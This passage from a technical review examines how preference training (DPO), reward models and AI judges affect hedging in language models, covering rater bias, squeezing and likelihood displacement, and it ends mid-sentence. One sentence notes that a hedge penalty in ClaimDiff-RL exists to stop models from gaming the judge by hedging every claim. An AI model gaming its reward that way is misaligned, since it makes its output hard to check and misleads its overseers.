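A low beta amplifies even a slight preference, as the earlier six-in-ten example showed, and the bias in the human rankings is even smaller than in that example. If "9% less often" means that hedged answers win 45.5% of comparisons with plain ones and lose 54.5%, the reward gap is $\log(54.5/45.5)$, or about 0.18.

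As DPO lowers the implicit reward of hedged answers, it gives more weight to pairs in which the hedged answer won and less to pairs in which it lost. The opposing effects on hedging balance once the implicit rewards of hedged and unhedged answers differ by 0.18. By then, the log-odds of hedging have fallen by 0.36 at a beta of 0.5, and by 1.8 at a beta of 0.1.

| | Beta of 0.5 | Beta of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
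| Odds of hedging, as a share of the reference model's odds | 70% | 16% |
| Hedge rate, if the reference model hedges in 30% of answers | 23% | 7% |

The phrase "9% less often" could also mean that hedged answers win 91 times for every 100 wins by plain ones. In that case, hedged answers would keep 83% of their original odds at a beta of 0.5 and 39% at 0.1.

Both calculations apply the same penalty to every prompt. Suppose instead that hedged answers win 60% of comparisons on half the prompts, where doubt is appropriate, and 31% on the other half. The average is still 45.5%. But at a beta of 0.1, a model that started with a hedge rate of 30% everywhere would end at 96% on the first half and almost zero on the second. Its overall hedge rate would rise to 48%, and its hedges would be much more informative. To predict what DPO will do to hedging, we therefore need to know which hedged answers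 won, as well as the average win rate.

The figures also describe the ideal solution, where the pushes for and against hedging balance. A surplus of 55 hedges in 10,000 pairs is a weak signal, and a short training run may stop well before that point. Zhou and colleagues expected the bias to affect DPO as well as RLHF, but they did not train a model to test this.

### Newer reward models and AI judges

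When a reward model or a language model ranks the answers, as one did for Ministral 3 and Apertus 1.5, any bias in that model passes directly into the preference pairs.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on answers that differed only in a hedge. The direct version began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from four benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. They argue that a good reward model should rank direct right answers first, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers. Under this ranking, a reward model should penalise hedging somewhat when the answer is right.

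The models departed from this order in two cases. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. When both answers were wrong, they usually scored the direct one higher.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer (range over benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
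| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 27–39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2–10% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3–24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 6–63% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 1–10% |

Zhou and colleagues examined the DeBERTa model, which penalised hedged right answers less heavily than the four newer models did. Its smaller penalty does not show better judgement, because it performed at chance on ordinary mathematics answers and so had little accuracy to lose. The 63% figure is for AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong options. On that benchmark, the model scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged one 85% of the time when it ranked the options correctly, but only 24% of the time when it ranked them wrongly. A reward model can thus score hedged answers higher where its own knowledge is weak, but Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the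 direct version at least 87% of the time in both situations.

Some AI judges show a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added hedges and strengtheners to 2,000 answers to factual questions without changing their content. Five language models, given the correct answers, then marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in their original form and 73.7% once they contained a hedge. For Llama-3-8B, the share fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. For Llama-3-70B, it fell by only three points, and GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones.

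A second test in the same paper is closer to how developers build preference pairs. Llama-3-70B preferred a stronger GPT model's output to a weaker one's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's output, that share fell to 22.8%. The change in log-odds is about 1.57, nearly nine times the gap in the human rankings. If a judge with that bias labelled the pairs, the ideal policy would keep about 4% of the original odds of hedging at a beta of 0.5, and less than a millionth at 0.1. All five judges are from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were generally less sensitive to hedges, so current judges may be less biased.

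Human judges in the same paper hardly reacted to hedges. Three people marked 100 plain answers and 100 hedged ones, and their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain answers and 87.0% on the hedged ones. This is compatible with the rankings Zhou and colleagues studied, because checking an answer against a reference is a different task from saying which answer one would rather receive. It suggests that instructions to raters matter, since a rater who has to decide whether an answer is correct has less reason to penalise its tone.

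### Other reasons why hedged answers lose

The human rankings compare different answers, not two wordings of one answer, so hedged answers may lose because they are worse. Imagine a rater who always picks a right answer over a wrong one, tosses a coin otherwise, and has no opinion about hedges. If $p_h$ is the share of hedged answers that are right and $p_u$ the share of unhedged ones, and the two vary independently, hedged answers win with probability

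$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_h - p_u}{2}$$

An accuracy gap of nine percentage points is enough to give hedged answers a win rate of 45.5%. Sadi and colleagues found a much larger gap in the five models they studied, where 36% of hedged answers and 60% of unhedged ones were right. That gap would give hedged answers a win rate of only 38%. The real effect is probably smaller, because raters miss errors and accuracy matters less in summaries and casual conversation. But a preference for correct answers could still explain the whole penalty in the rankings, so the penalty is weak evidence that people dislike hedges themselves.

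If the reward depends only on accuracy, the ideal policy keeps the reference model's ratio of hedged to unhedged versions of each answer. Hedging falls overall only because wrong answers, which were hedged more often, become rarer. A real model may instead learn to avoid hedges, since a hedge is easier to detect than a factual error and predicts rejection in the same pairs. It could then stop hedging on questions it still gets wrong.

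Length is a less convincing explanation for the bias against hedging. A hedge makes an answer longer, and Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise long-winded answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B picked the right answer to mathematics problems 81% of the time when it was concise, but 56% when a rewrite had made it nearly three times as long. The DeBERTa model favoured long answers but still scored hedged ones lower, so length cannot explain its bias. For the newer models, replacing the hedge with a neutral opening of the same length would show whether they penalise the hedging or the added length.

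Raters may also have good reason to penalise hedges that a writer uses to avoid commitment. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, includes such a penalty in its reward. A program counts words such as "possibly", "perhaps" and "seems", and allows a quota that grows with the length of the caption. Each hedge above the quota multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five of them reduce it to about 61% of its original value. This is meant to stop models from gaming the judge by hedging every claim, which makes a caption hard to prove wrong. But the program cannot detect whether the picture is ambiguous, so it penalises justified hedges above the quota as much as evasive ones. The method uses reinforcement learning rather than DPO, but raters who dislike evasive answers could introduce a similar penalty into preference pairs.

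### A preference for likely wording

Raters could also thin out hedges without reacting to doubt at all, if they simply favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They point to psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to believe what is easy to read. Their model of the reward adds a bonus for text that a language model finds likely:

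$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the real usefulness of the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (The full version includes a noise term.) Substituting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

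If several answers are equally useful, only the first factor, the reference model's probability raised to the power $\gamma$, distinguishes them. When $\gamma$ is above one, this has the same effect as sampling at a lower temperature, except that training makes the change permanent. For example, if the reference model opens an answer with "It's" 60% of the time, "I think it's" 30% and "Perhaps it's" 10%, and $\gamma$ is 2, the new probabilities are 78%, 20% and 2%. The least likely opening loses the largest share of its probability, whether or not it is a hedge.

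Typicality bias would therefore make hedges more common on questions where the reference model usually hedges, because a hedge is the typical wording there. A dislike of hedges would instead make them less common on every question.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer for correctness and for overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness score, the answer with the higher probability under a language model tended to score higher for helpfulness. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5.

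The coefficient of 0.57 cannot go straight into the formula, because it was estimated using the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, 0.57 on the average is 0.0057 on the total, which makes $\gamma$ only 1.06 at a beta of 0.1. Without this conversion, $\gamma$ would be 2.1 at a beta of 0.5 and 6.7 at 0.1, and the second value would nearly eliminate every wording except the most likely one. Helpfulness scores are also not on the Bradley-Terry scale. The study gives good evidence that the bias exists, but not that it is strong enough to remove most unlikely wording.

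Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems written by a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model at each stage of training. Out of a maximum of 100%, diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. DPO nearly halved the remaining diversity, but supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rankings, had already removed more. They did not count hedges. If raters do favour typical text, collecting more rankings would not remove that bias, because even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve it, as Skobelev and colleagues note.

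Other experiments confirm that output can narrow without any preference data. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured how far the actual choices were from the target on a scale from 0 to 1. For the open model OLMo 2, the average distance was 0.24 before any fine-tuning, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. It also rose from 0.20 in the base version of Mistral 7B v0.3 to 0.45 in the instruction-tuned version, which its developers describe as having had only supervised fine-tuning. The task involves no hedging, but the results show that biased raters cannot be the whole cause of concentrated output.

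Calibration can also deteriorate when the preference pairs don't depend on raters' tastes. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B with DPO at a beta of 0.05. The chosen answers were the correct labels from several datasets, and the rejected ones were random wrong options or, for open questions, an empty string. After DPO, the model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely than after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The paper measured confidence, not hedging, and few developers would use an empty string as a rejected answer, so the result may not carry over to ordinary preference pairs.

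### Correcting the reward

Fein and colleagues removed most of the bias against hedged answers from existing reward models without retraining them. They averaged each model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and used the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then subtracted each answer's component along that direction before the model calculated its score. The average accuracy loss on correct but hedged answers fell from 22.6 points to roughly zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. A developer could use the corrected scores to choose answers for DPO, but Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with them, so their effect on hedging in its output is unknown.

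Leng and colleagues found that reward models score answers with high numerical confidence ratings (7 to 10) above those with low ones (0 to 3), whether the answer is good or bad. The implicit reward of the Tulu 2 model trained with DPO showed the same bias. Ordinary preference data seldom contains such ratings, so the models must have generalised the bias from other features of the text.

Their first correction, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on four versions of each pair. The chosen answer should score higher with a high rating than with a low one, and the rejected answer should score higher with a low rating. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

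$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

In this formula, $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its rating, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer one point above the average gains 0.8 if $s$ is 0.9 and loses 0.8 if $s$ is 0.1. The signs reverse for an answer one point below the average.

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama 3 8B had a calibration error of 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 with PPO-M and 0.046 with PPO-C. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 77%. But the confidence ratings did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one was 58% after ordinary PPO, 56% with PPO-M and 58% with PPO-C. Most of the improvement in calibration probably came from lower ratings across the board. A model that changed its hedging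 in the same way would add "I think" to more answers but no more selectively, which would help readers little.

Leng and colleagues also adapted PPO-M to DPO. Their calibrated DPO adds two comparisons to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - w\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w, \mathrm{high}) - \hat r_\theta(y_w, \mathrm{low})\big) + \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_l, \mathrm{low}) - \hat r_\theta(y_l, \mathrm{high})\big)\Big]$$

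The weight $w$ sets how much the extra comparisons count, and "high" and "low" are the ratings at the end of each answer. The reported results show a lower calibration error than with standard DPO and no loss of accuracy. Replacing the low rating with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" would train the model to hedge. The method would still treat every rejected answer as doubtful, although raters also reject correct answers for being dull or badly organised.

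### Pairs that reward justified hedges

*LACIE* (2024) avoids that problem by checking whether answers are correct. It samples answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions from the model being trained. A second model, Mistral 7B, acts as a listener and accepts or rejects each answer based on its wording. *LACIE* then applies ordinary DPO to preference pairs based on both correctness and the listener's decision. This favours confident wording for right answers and doubtful wording for wrong ones.

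The paper reports substantially better calibration after training. It measures confidence as the probability that the listener gives to an answer, so it tests linguistic calibration with a model in place of human readers. This is closer to testing hedging than the studies of numerical ratings are, and the result suggests that DPO can teach a model to express doubt when the pairs reward it. However, the calibration error excludes questions that the model declined to answer, so part of the gain could come from refusing hard questions instead of hedging on them.

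## Why pushing down a rejected answer drains other unlikely words

Hedges can lose probability even if the preference data is neutral about them, through the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described. Pushing down a rejected token also changes the probability of tokens that neither answer uses at that position, and the unlikely ones tend to become even less likely.

### One push on one token

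Suppose a model has written "The cause" and has four options for the next word: "is" (80%), "may" (12%), "might" (5%) and "was" (3%). The rejected answer continues with "was". To make "was" less probable, gradient descent changes the logit of each token $i$ by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y])$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's current probability and $y$ is the rejected token. The term $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ equals 1 for the rejected token and 0 for all others. The step size $\eta$ combines the learning rate, the DPO weight on the pair and the magnitude of the model's internal activations. The rejected token's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to that token's current probability. With a step size of 1, the result is:

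| Next word | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.899 |
| may | 0.12 | +0.12 | 0.068 |
| might | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.027 |
| was (rejected) | 0.03 | −0.97 | 0.006 |

"May" lost nearly half its probability, although no preference pair contained it and its logit rose. This happened because the logit of "is" rose more. About three-quarters of the probability that "is" gained came from "may" and "might", and the rest came from the rejected word.

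*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, explains the result intuitively. An update can make a token less probable by lowering its logit or by enlarging the softmax's denominator. Raising the largest logit enlarges the denominator the most, so the gradient raises that logit more than any other.

A step size of 1 is useful for illustration but unrealistically large. At 0.01, "may" would lose only about 0.5% of its probability, so a visible loss requires many updates that push in the same direction.

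The formula applies to hedges in the same way as to other words. If "may" had started at 80% and "is" at 12%, the same step would have raised "may" to 90%. Squeezing should therefore reduce hedging where a model usually writes plain statements and increase it where the model usually hedges. Typicality bias in the raters would produce the same pattern.

Hedges may still be at a disadvantage if a model splits the probability of hedging among several wordings. Suppose "is" has 40%, five different hedges have 11% each, and the rejected word has 5%. The model is more likely to hedge than not, but "is" is the most likely single token. A step of size 1 raises "is" to 49% and cuts the hedges' combined share from 55% to 50%.

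### Guarantees and tendencies

Ren and Sutherland analyse a simplified model in which only the output layer learns and the update only pushes down the rejected token. They prove that the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains probability, for any starting distribution and any step size. Whether the remaining tokens gain or lose probability depends on the starting distribution.

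For a small step, the change in a bystander's log-probability is

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \eta\,(p_i - S + p_y), \qquad S = \sum_j p_j^2$$

$S$ measures how concentrated the distribution is. It equals 1 if one token has all the probability and is close to zero if thousands of tokens share the probability evenly. A bystander gains probability only if its current probability is above $S - p_y$. In the example, $S$ is 0.658 and $p_y$ is 0.03, so the threshold is 0.628 and only "is" exceeds it.

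The threshold also explains the tendencies that Ren and Sutherland describe. In a flat distribution, $S$ and $p_y$ are equal, so the threshold is zero and all the other tokens gain. As the distribution becomes more concentrated, $S$ rises and fewer tokens exceed the threshold. A language model's distribution is usually concentrated, because only a few of its many thousands of tokens fit at most points in a sentence.

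An unlikely rejected token makes the effect worse because it raises the threshold. If the rejected token had been "is", which had a probability of 80%, the threshold would have been below zero, and the same step would have raised "may" from 12% to 15% and "might" from 5% to 6%.

The push on the other logits also does not fade as the rejected token's probability approaches zero. Suppose "was" had a probability of 3% but were not the rejected word, and the rejected word had almost no probability to begin with. The step would still cut "may" to about 6.8%. Only the DPO weight can shrink such an update, and that weight depends on how far training has separated the two complete answers, not on how unlikely the rejected answer has become.

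### Cancellation while the answers share a prefix

A DPO update also pushes up the chosen answer. Where both answers have the same text so far, the two pushes act on the same set of logits, and most of their effects cancel. If the chosen token is $w$ and the rejected token is $l$, the total change in each logit is

$$\eta\,(\mathbf{1}[i=w] - p_i) + \eta\,(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=l]) = \eta\,(\mathbf{1}[i=w] - \mathbf{1}[i=l])$$

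The probability terms, which caused the squeezing, have disappeared. Only the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens move directly, and if both answers use the same token, no logits move.

The softmax can still raise or lower the probabilities of bystander tokens, but it changes them all by the same factor, and the direction depends on which token raters preferred. If raters prefer "is" to "was" after "The cause", a step of size 1 cuts "may" from 12% to 5%. If they prefer "was" to "is", the same step raises "may" from 12% to 22%. With small steps and neutral preferences, these changes roughly offset each other. Squeezing does not average out, because it favours the most likely token whichever unlikely token the rejected answer contains.

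Squeezing therefore acts after the answers diverge. In Ren's example, the chosen answer begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe". Both start with "I", so the pushes on the first word cancel completely. At the second word, only the logits of "think" and "don't" move. From the third word on, the pushes apply in different contexts, "I think" and "I don't", so they offset each other only to the extent that the model treats those contexts as similar.

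Squeezing therefore never acts directly on "Perhaps" as an opening word, because the first word of every answer follows the same prompt. It can act directly on a "may" in the middle of a sentence, but only in text that continues a rejected answer, which the model is learning not to write. To remove hedges from the answers that users see, squeezing has to spread to other contexts through the model's shared weights. According to Ren, how much it spreads depends on how severe the squeezing is, how similar the contexts are, and how confident the model already is in the other context.

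Ren tested whether the effect persists when each rejected answer is paired with a chosen one, using a toy model that has a vocabulary of 16 tokens and predicts each token from the previous one. The chosen and rejected sequences were random tokens of equal length. Training on the chosen sequences alone made the predictions flatter, whereas training on both made them more concentrated. According to Ren, this happens because upward pushes raise different tokens each time, while downward pushes repeatedly send probability to whichever token is already most likely.

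The design favoured no token over another, so the result supports the idea that neutral data can narrow a model's output. The result is not conclusive, because two finite random sequences differ by chance, and fitting those differences also narrows the output.

### On-policy and off-policy rejected answers

The source of the rejected answers affects how much squeezing to expect. Suppose that, at some point after the answers diverge, the writer of the rejected answers uses token $i$ with probability $q_i$. If the pairs have equal weight, the average change in that token's logit from the downward push is

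$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_i] = \eta\,(p_i - q_i)$$

If raters' decisions don't depend on the token, $q_i$ equals $p_i$ for on-policy answers, and the average logit change is zero. Unlikely tokens in rejected answers still cause squeezing, but likely tokens appear more often and have the opposite effect. Off-policy answers lack this balance. If another writer uses the model's most likely token less often than the model does, the downward push raises that token's logit on average.

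Ren and Sutherland show the contrast in a classifier with 50 classes, most of which had very low probability. When they pushed down the most likely class, the other likely classes gained probability and the unlikely ones hardly changed. When they pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the top class gained probability and every other class lost it, including some that had been fairly likely.

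Most of the rejected answers for the larger Apertus 1.5 model were probably off-policy, whereas Ministral 3 uses on-policy answers, which should reduce squeezing. This benefit lasts only while the answers are fresh, because DPO makes rejected answers less probable, and a fixed set of on-policy answers gradually comes to resemble an off-policy one. Ren notes that ranking fresh answers usually requires a reward model, which DPO was meant to make unnecessary.

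Another option is to weaken the push on rejected answers that are already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai et al., 2025) does this for models that process both images and text. The method multiplies the rejected answer's log-probability ratio by a factor between 0 and 1, which approaches 0 as the answer's average log-probability per token falls. On COCO, a standard image-captioning benchmark, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 142.6 with this method and 136.9 with ordinary DPO. The score measures how closely captions match human-written ones, so it does not show whether the method preserved unlikely wording.

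### Tracking where the probability goes

To look for squeezing in real language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, both open families, in several sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used 5,000 random preference pairs from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless replies and another 5,000 from UltraFeedback, a set of answers ranked by a language model. They drew a probe set of 500 from the training examples and measured the log-probability of many kinds of text during training, including the chosen and rejected answers, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to unrelated questions, and sentences with their words shuffled.

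During DPO, the log-probability of all these texts fell, even that of the shuffled sentences, which resembled neither answer. The chosen answers also lost probability, though more slowly than the rejected ones. Rephrasings of chosen answers lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of rejected ones, so the model had learned something about the preferences.

Ren and Sutherland found the missing probability in what they call the greedy sequence. At each position in a chosen answer, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token, given the preceding words. The sum over the answer rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). For a 100-token answer, this would raise the top token's typical probability from 32% to 53%. By comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the chosen answers from −130 to −90.

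Each token in the greedy sequence is predicted from the preceding words of the chosen answer, not from the model's own earlier choices, so the model would not necessarily write that sequence. The sequence is useful for showing that the effect spreads, because the downward push acts on text that continues the rejected answer, but concentration also increased along the chosen answer. Ren found a similar rise when the preceding text was random words.

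Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on chosen answers for zero, one or ten epochs before DPO. The log-probabilities fell fastest during DPO in the models with the most fine-tuning, as the theory predicts. Longer fine-tuning concentrates the model's predictions and leaves the rejected answers less likely, and both should strengthen squeezing.

These experiments show that DPO moved probability towards the top tokens, but not that squeezing caused all of the shift. Preference data that favours typical wording would also concentrate the output, especially at a low beta. Eight epochs on 5,000 pairs is heavy training, so a single pass would probably produce a smaller change.

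Ren and Sutherland did not count hedges, and one output in Ren's thesis shows why it would be risky to infer a loss of hedging from greater concentration. After DPO, a model giving advice on calf exercises wrote "I'm not sure it's a good idea" and then kept repeating worried questions that began "What if it makes you". The thesis presents this output as an example of the repetition that squeezing can encourage.

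### Fine-tuning on rejected answers first

If unlikely rejected answers cause squeezing, making them more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by changing the supervised fine-tuning stage. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen1.5-1.8B on only the chosen answers, as usual, and another on both the chosen and rejected answers. They then applied identical DPO training to both copies, using the Anthropic data.

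Squeezing was weaker in the second copy, as predicted. The greedy sequence lost probability at the start of DPO and ended well below its level in the first copy, and the other tracked answers fell more slowly. Because the DPO stage was the same for both copies, this is better evidence for the mechanism than the tracking results alone. However, the second copy was fine-tuned on twice as many answers, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the rejected answers' likelihood.

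GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku then compared the two copies' answers to 1,000 test questions, leaving out degenerate ones. The table shows how often each judge preferred the copy that had learned from both kinds of answer:

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Learning from rejected answers made the model slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the judges differ by 9 to 14 percentage points after DPO. The win rates are also weak evidence about hedging, since a judge biased against hedges could prefer the second copy if it hedged less, or undervalue it if it hedged more.

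A hedge count for this remedy would also be hard to interpret. Fine-tuning on rejected answers teaches the model any hedges they contain, and hedges were slightly more common in rejected answers in the human rankings that Zhou and colleagues studied. If the second copy hedged more after DPO, the cause could be weaker squeezing or the additional fine-tuning. Counting hedges in both copies' answers just before and after DPO would help to separate the two effects.

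Ren warns that the method is riskier when rejected answers contain harmful material, because fine-tuning on them would teach the model to produce it. Ren suggests fine-tuning on a varied set of acceptable answers instead, so that the model's predictions are flatter when DPO begins. The set could include hedged and plain versions of the same answer.

### Curvature and a sharpness-aware remedy

Later papers have explained squeezing in other terms and proposed further remedies, although none of them counts hedges. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, analysed the residual, which is the model's distribution minus a target that puts all the probability on one token. For a small step, the residual $g$ changes roughly as follows:

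$$g_{\mathrm{new}} \approx (I - \eta H)\,g \ \text{(chosen)}, \qquad g_{\mathrm{new}} \approx (I + \eta H)\,g \ \text{(rejected)}$$

The matrix $H$ is the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the logits move. Pushing towards a chosen token shrinks the residual, which weakens later pushes, but pushing away from a rejected token enlarges it, most quickly in the directions with the highest curvature. Those directions mostly involve tokens that already have substantial probability, because the entries of $H$ are built from products of the probabilities. Squeezing therefore reinforces itself unless the DPO weight shrinks quickly enough to stop it.

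The proposed remedy adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights do not raise the loss much. At each step, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. For rejected answers, this slows the growth of the residual most where curvature is highest. Luo and colleagues shift only the output layer, which contains under 5% of the weights in Pythia-2.8B, so training takes just 2–3% longer.

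Luo and colleagues tracked log-probabilities in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B and found that the remedy stopped the most confident responses from gaining probability, as the theory predicts. It also improved output quality, as judged by GPT-5-mini. On dialogue, Pythia-2.8B beat its fine-tuned starting point 70.5% of the time after ordinary DPO and 72.3% with the remedy. On summaries of Reddit posts, the rate rose from 84.2% to 89.6%. The size of the shift needs tuning, because the largest value they tried lowered the dialogue win rate to 65.5%, below that of ordinary DPO.

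Luo and colleagues also measured how often a small model, Gemma-2B-IT, refused harmful requests. On test prompts, the refusal rate was 72.3% before training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after DPO with the remedy. Refusal rates don't measure hedging, because a model can refuse more often while stating its other answers more confidently. They also treat "likelihood displacement" as another name for squeezing, but that term describes a fall in the chosen answer's probability, which can have other causes.

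### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

Other training methods that push down bad answers could have the same side effect. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on up to 10,000 mathematics problems and regularly measured Pass@128, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 128 attempts. On the 2025 AIME competition, this share did not rise steadily with more training. Huo and colleagues attribute this to squeezing, which would keep the model from trying unusual solutions.

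This evidence is indirect, since Pass@128 could also stall because the remaining problems are too hard for the model. GRPO's answers are also on-policy when sampled, which should limit squeezing. Huo and colleagues argue that the damage comes mainly from wrong answers with extremely low probability under the model.

Their remedy alternates GRPO with a stage that trains the model on some of its own earlier answers, favouring those to which it assigns the lowest probability. This raised the Pass@128 of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 53.3% to 63.3% on BRUMO, another mathematics competition. The extra stage does not select answers for their wording, so it could bring back unlikely hedges along with other unlikely text, but it does not train the model to use those hedges where its answers are doubtful.

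## How similar answer pairs lower the chosen answer too

A hedge can lose probability even when it appears in the answer that raters preferred. DPO's loss improves when the gap between the two answers grows, which can happen while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the chosen answers' average log-probability falls during training even though the loss improves. Ren and Sutherland saw it in their tracking experiments. Both squeezing and similarity between the two answers can contribute to it. Similarity matters for hedging because a hedged answer and a plain one can share almost every word except the hedge.

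### How each answer's gradient affects the other

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. Each is the direction in which to move the model's weights to make that answer more likely as fast as possible. A DPO step moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$, so for a small step the log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

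Here $C$ is the learning rate times the DPO weight on the pair. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large and positive when the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, and negative when they oppose each other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024).

Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the chosen gradient and 9 for the rejected one, and their inner product is 5. In units of $C$, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected answer's by −4, so both fall while the gap grows by 3. If the inner product were 2, the chosen answer's log-probability would rise by 2 and the rejected answer's would fall by 7.

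The chosen answer's probability falls only if the inner product of the two answers' gradients exceeds the squared length of the chosen answer's gradient, which requires the rejected answer's gradient to be longer. Yuan and colleagues found that it often is. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) calculated the inner product for Llama 3 8B on test pairs from UltraFeedback and found it positive for 71.4% of them. In those pairs, training against the rejected answer also pushes the chosen answer's probability down, though not always enough to cause a net fall.

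The same reasoning covers a bystander hedge $h$, which appears in neither answer:

$$\Delta \log \pi(h) \approx C\big(\langle g_h, g_w\rangle - \langle g_h, g_l\rangle\big)$$

The hedge gains probability if its gradient aligns better with the chosen answer's gradient than with the rejected answer's, and loses probability otherwise, so predicting the direction requires knowing the gradients. If only the output layer is trained, the second term gives the squeezing formula for a token at the same position.

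### Shared words after the difference

Yuan and colleagues also worked out where in an answer the fall occurs, using two answers of equal length that differ in one token in the middle. They assumed that updates to one answer carry over to the same positions in the other. The tokens before the difference keep the same probability, and the chosen token at the difference becomes more likely. The shared tokens after it become less likely in the chosen answer if the model gives them a higher probability after the chosen token than after the rejected one. A token that the model already predicts well gets only a weak upward push, so the downward push from the rejected answer outweighs it. The chosen answer's probability falls further when the shared ending is longer.

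In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer gained probability when the two answers were "Positive" and "Negative". It lost probability when both answers ended in "sentiment", and lost more when they ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients for the words the answers shared were much more closely aligned.

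The ordering supports the explanation, but the exact condition did not predict the result correctly. The chosen answers with shared endings became less likely even though the measured inner products were below the threshold. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was not accurate enough.

### Which words gain instead

Shared endings can't be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues found falls in answers of a single token. Their explanation concerns the last stage of the model. The model summarises the text so far in a vector, the hidden state $h$, and has a vector $W_v$, the unembedding, for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The logit of a token is the inner product of the two. DPO shifts the hidden state along $W_w - W_l$, the difference between the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens, and this raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points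 the same way. The chosen token's log-probability changes more negatively the larger this sum is:

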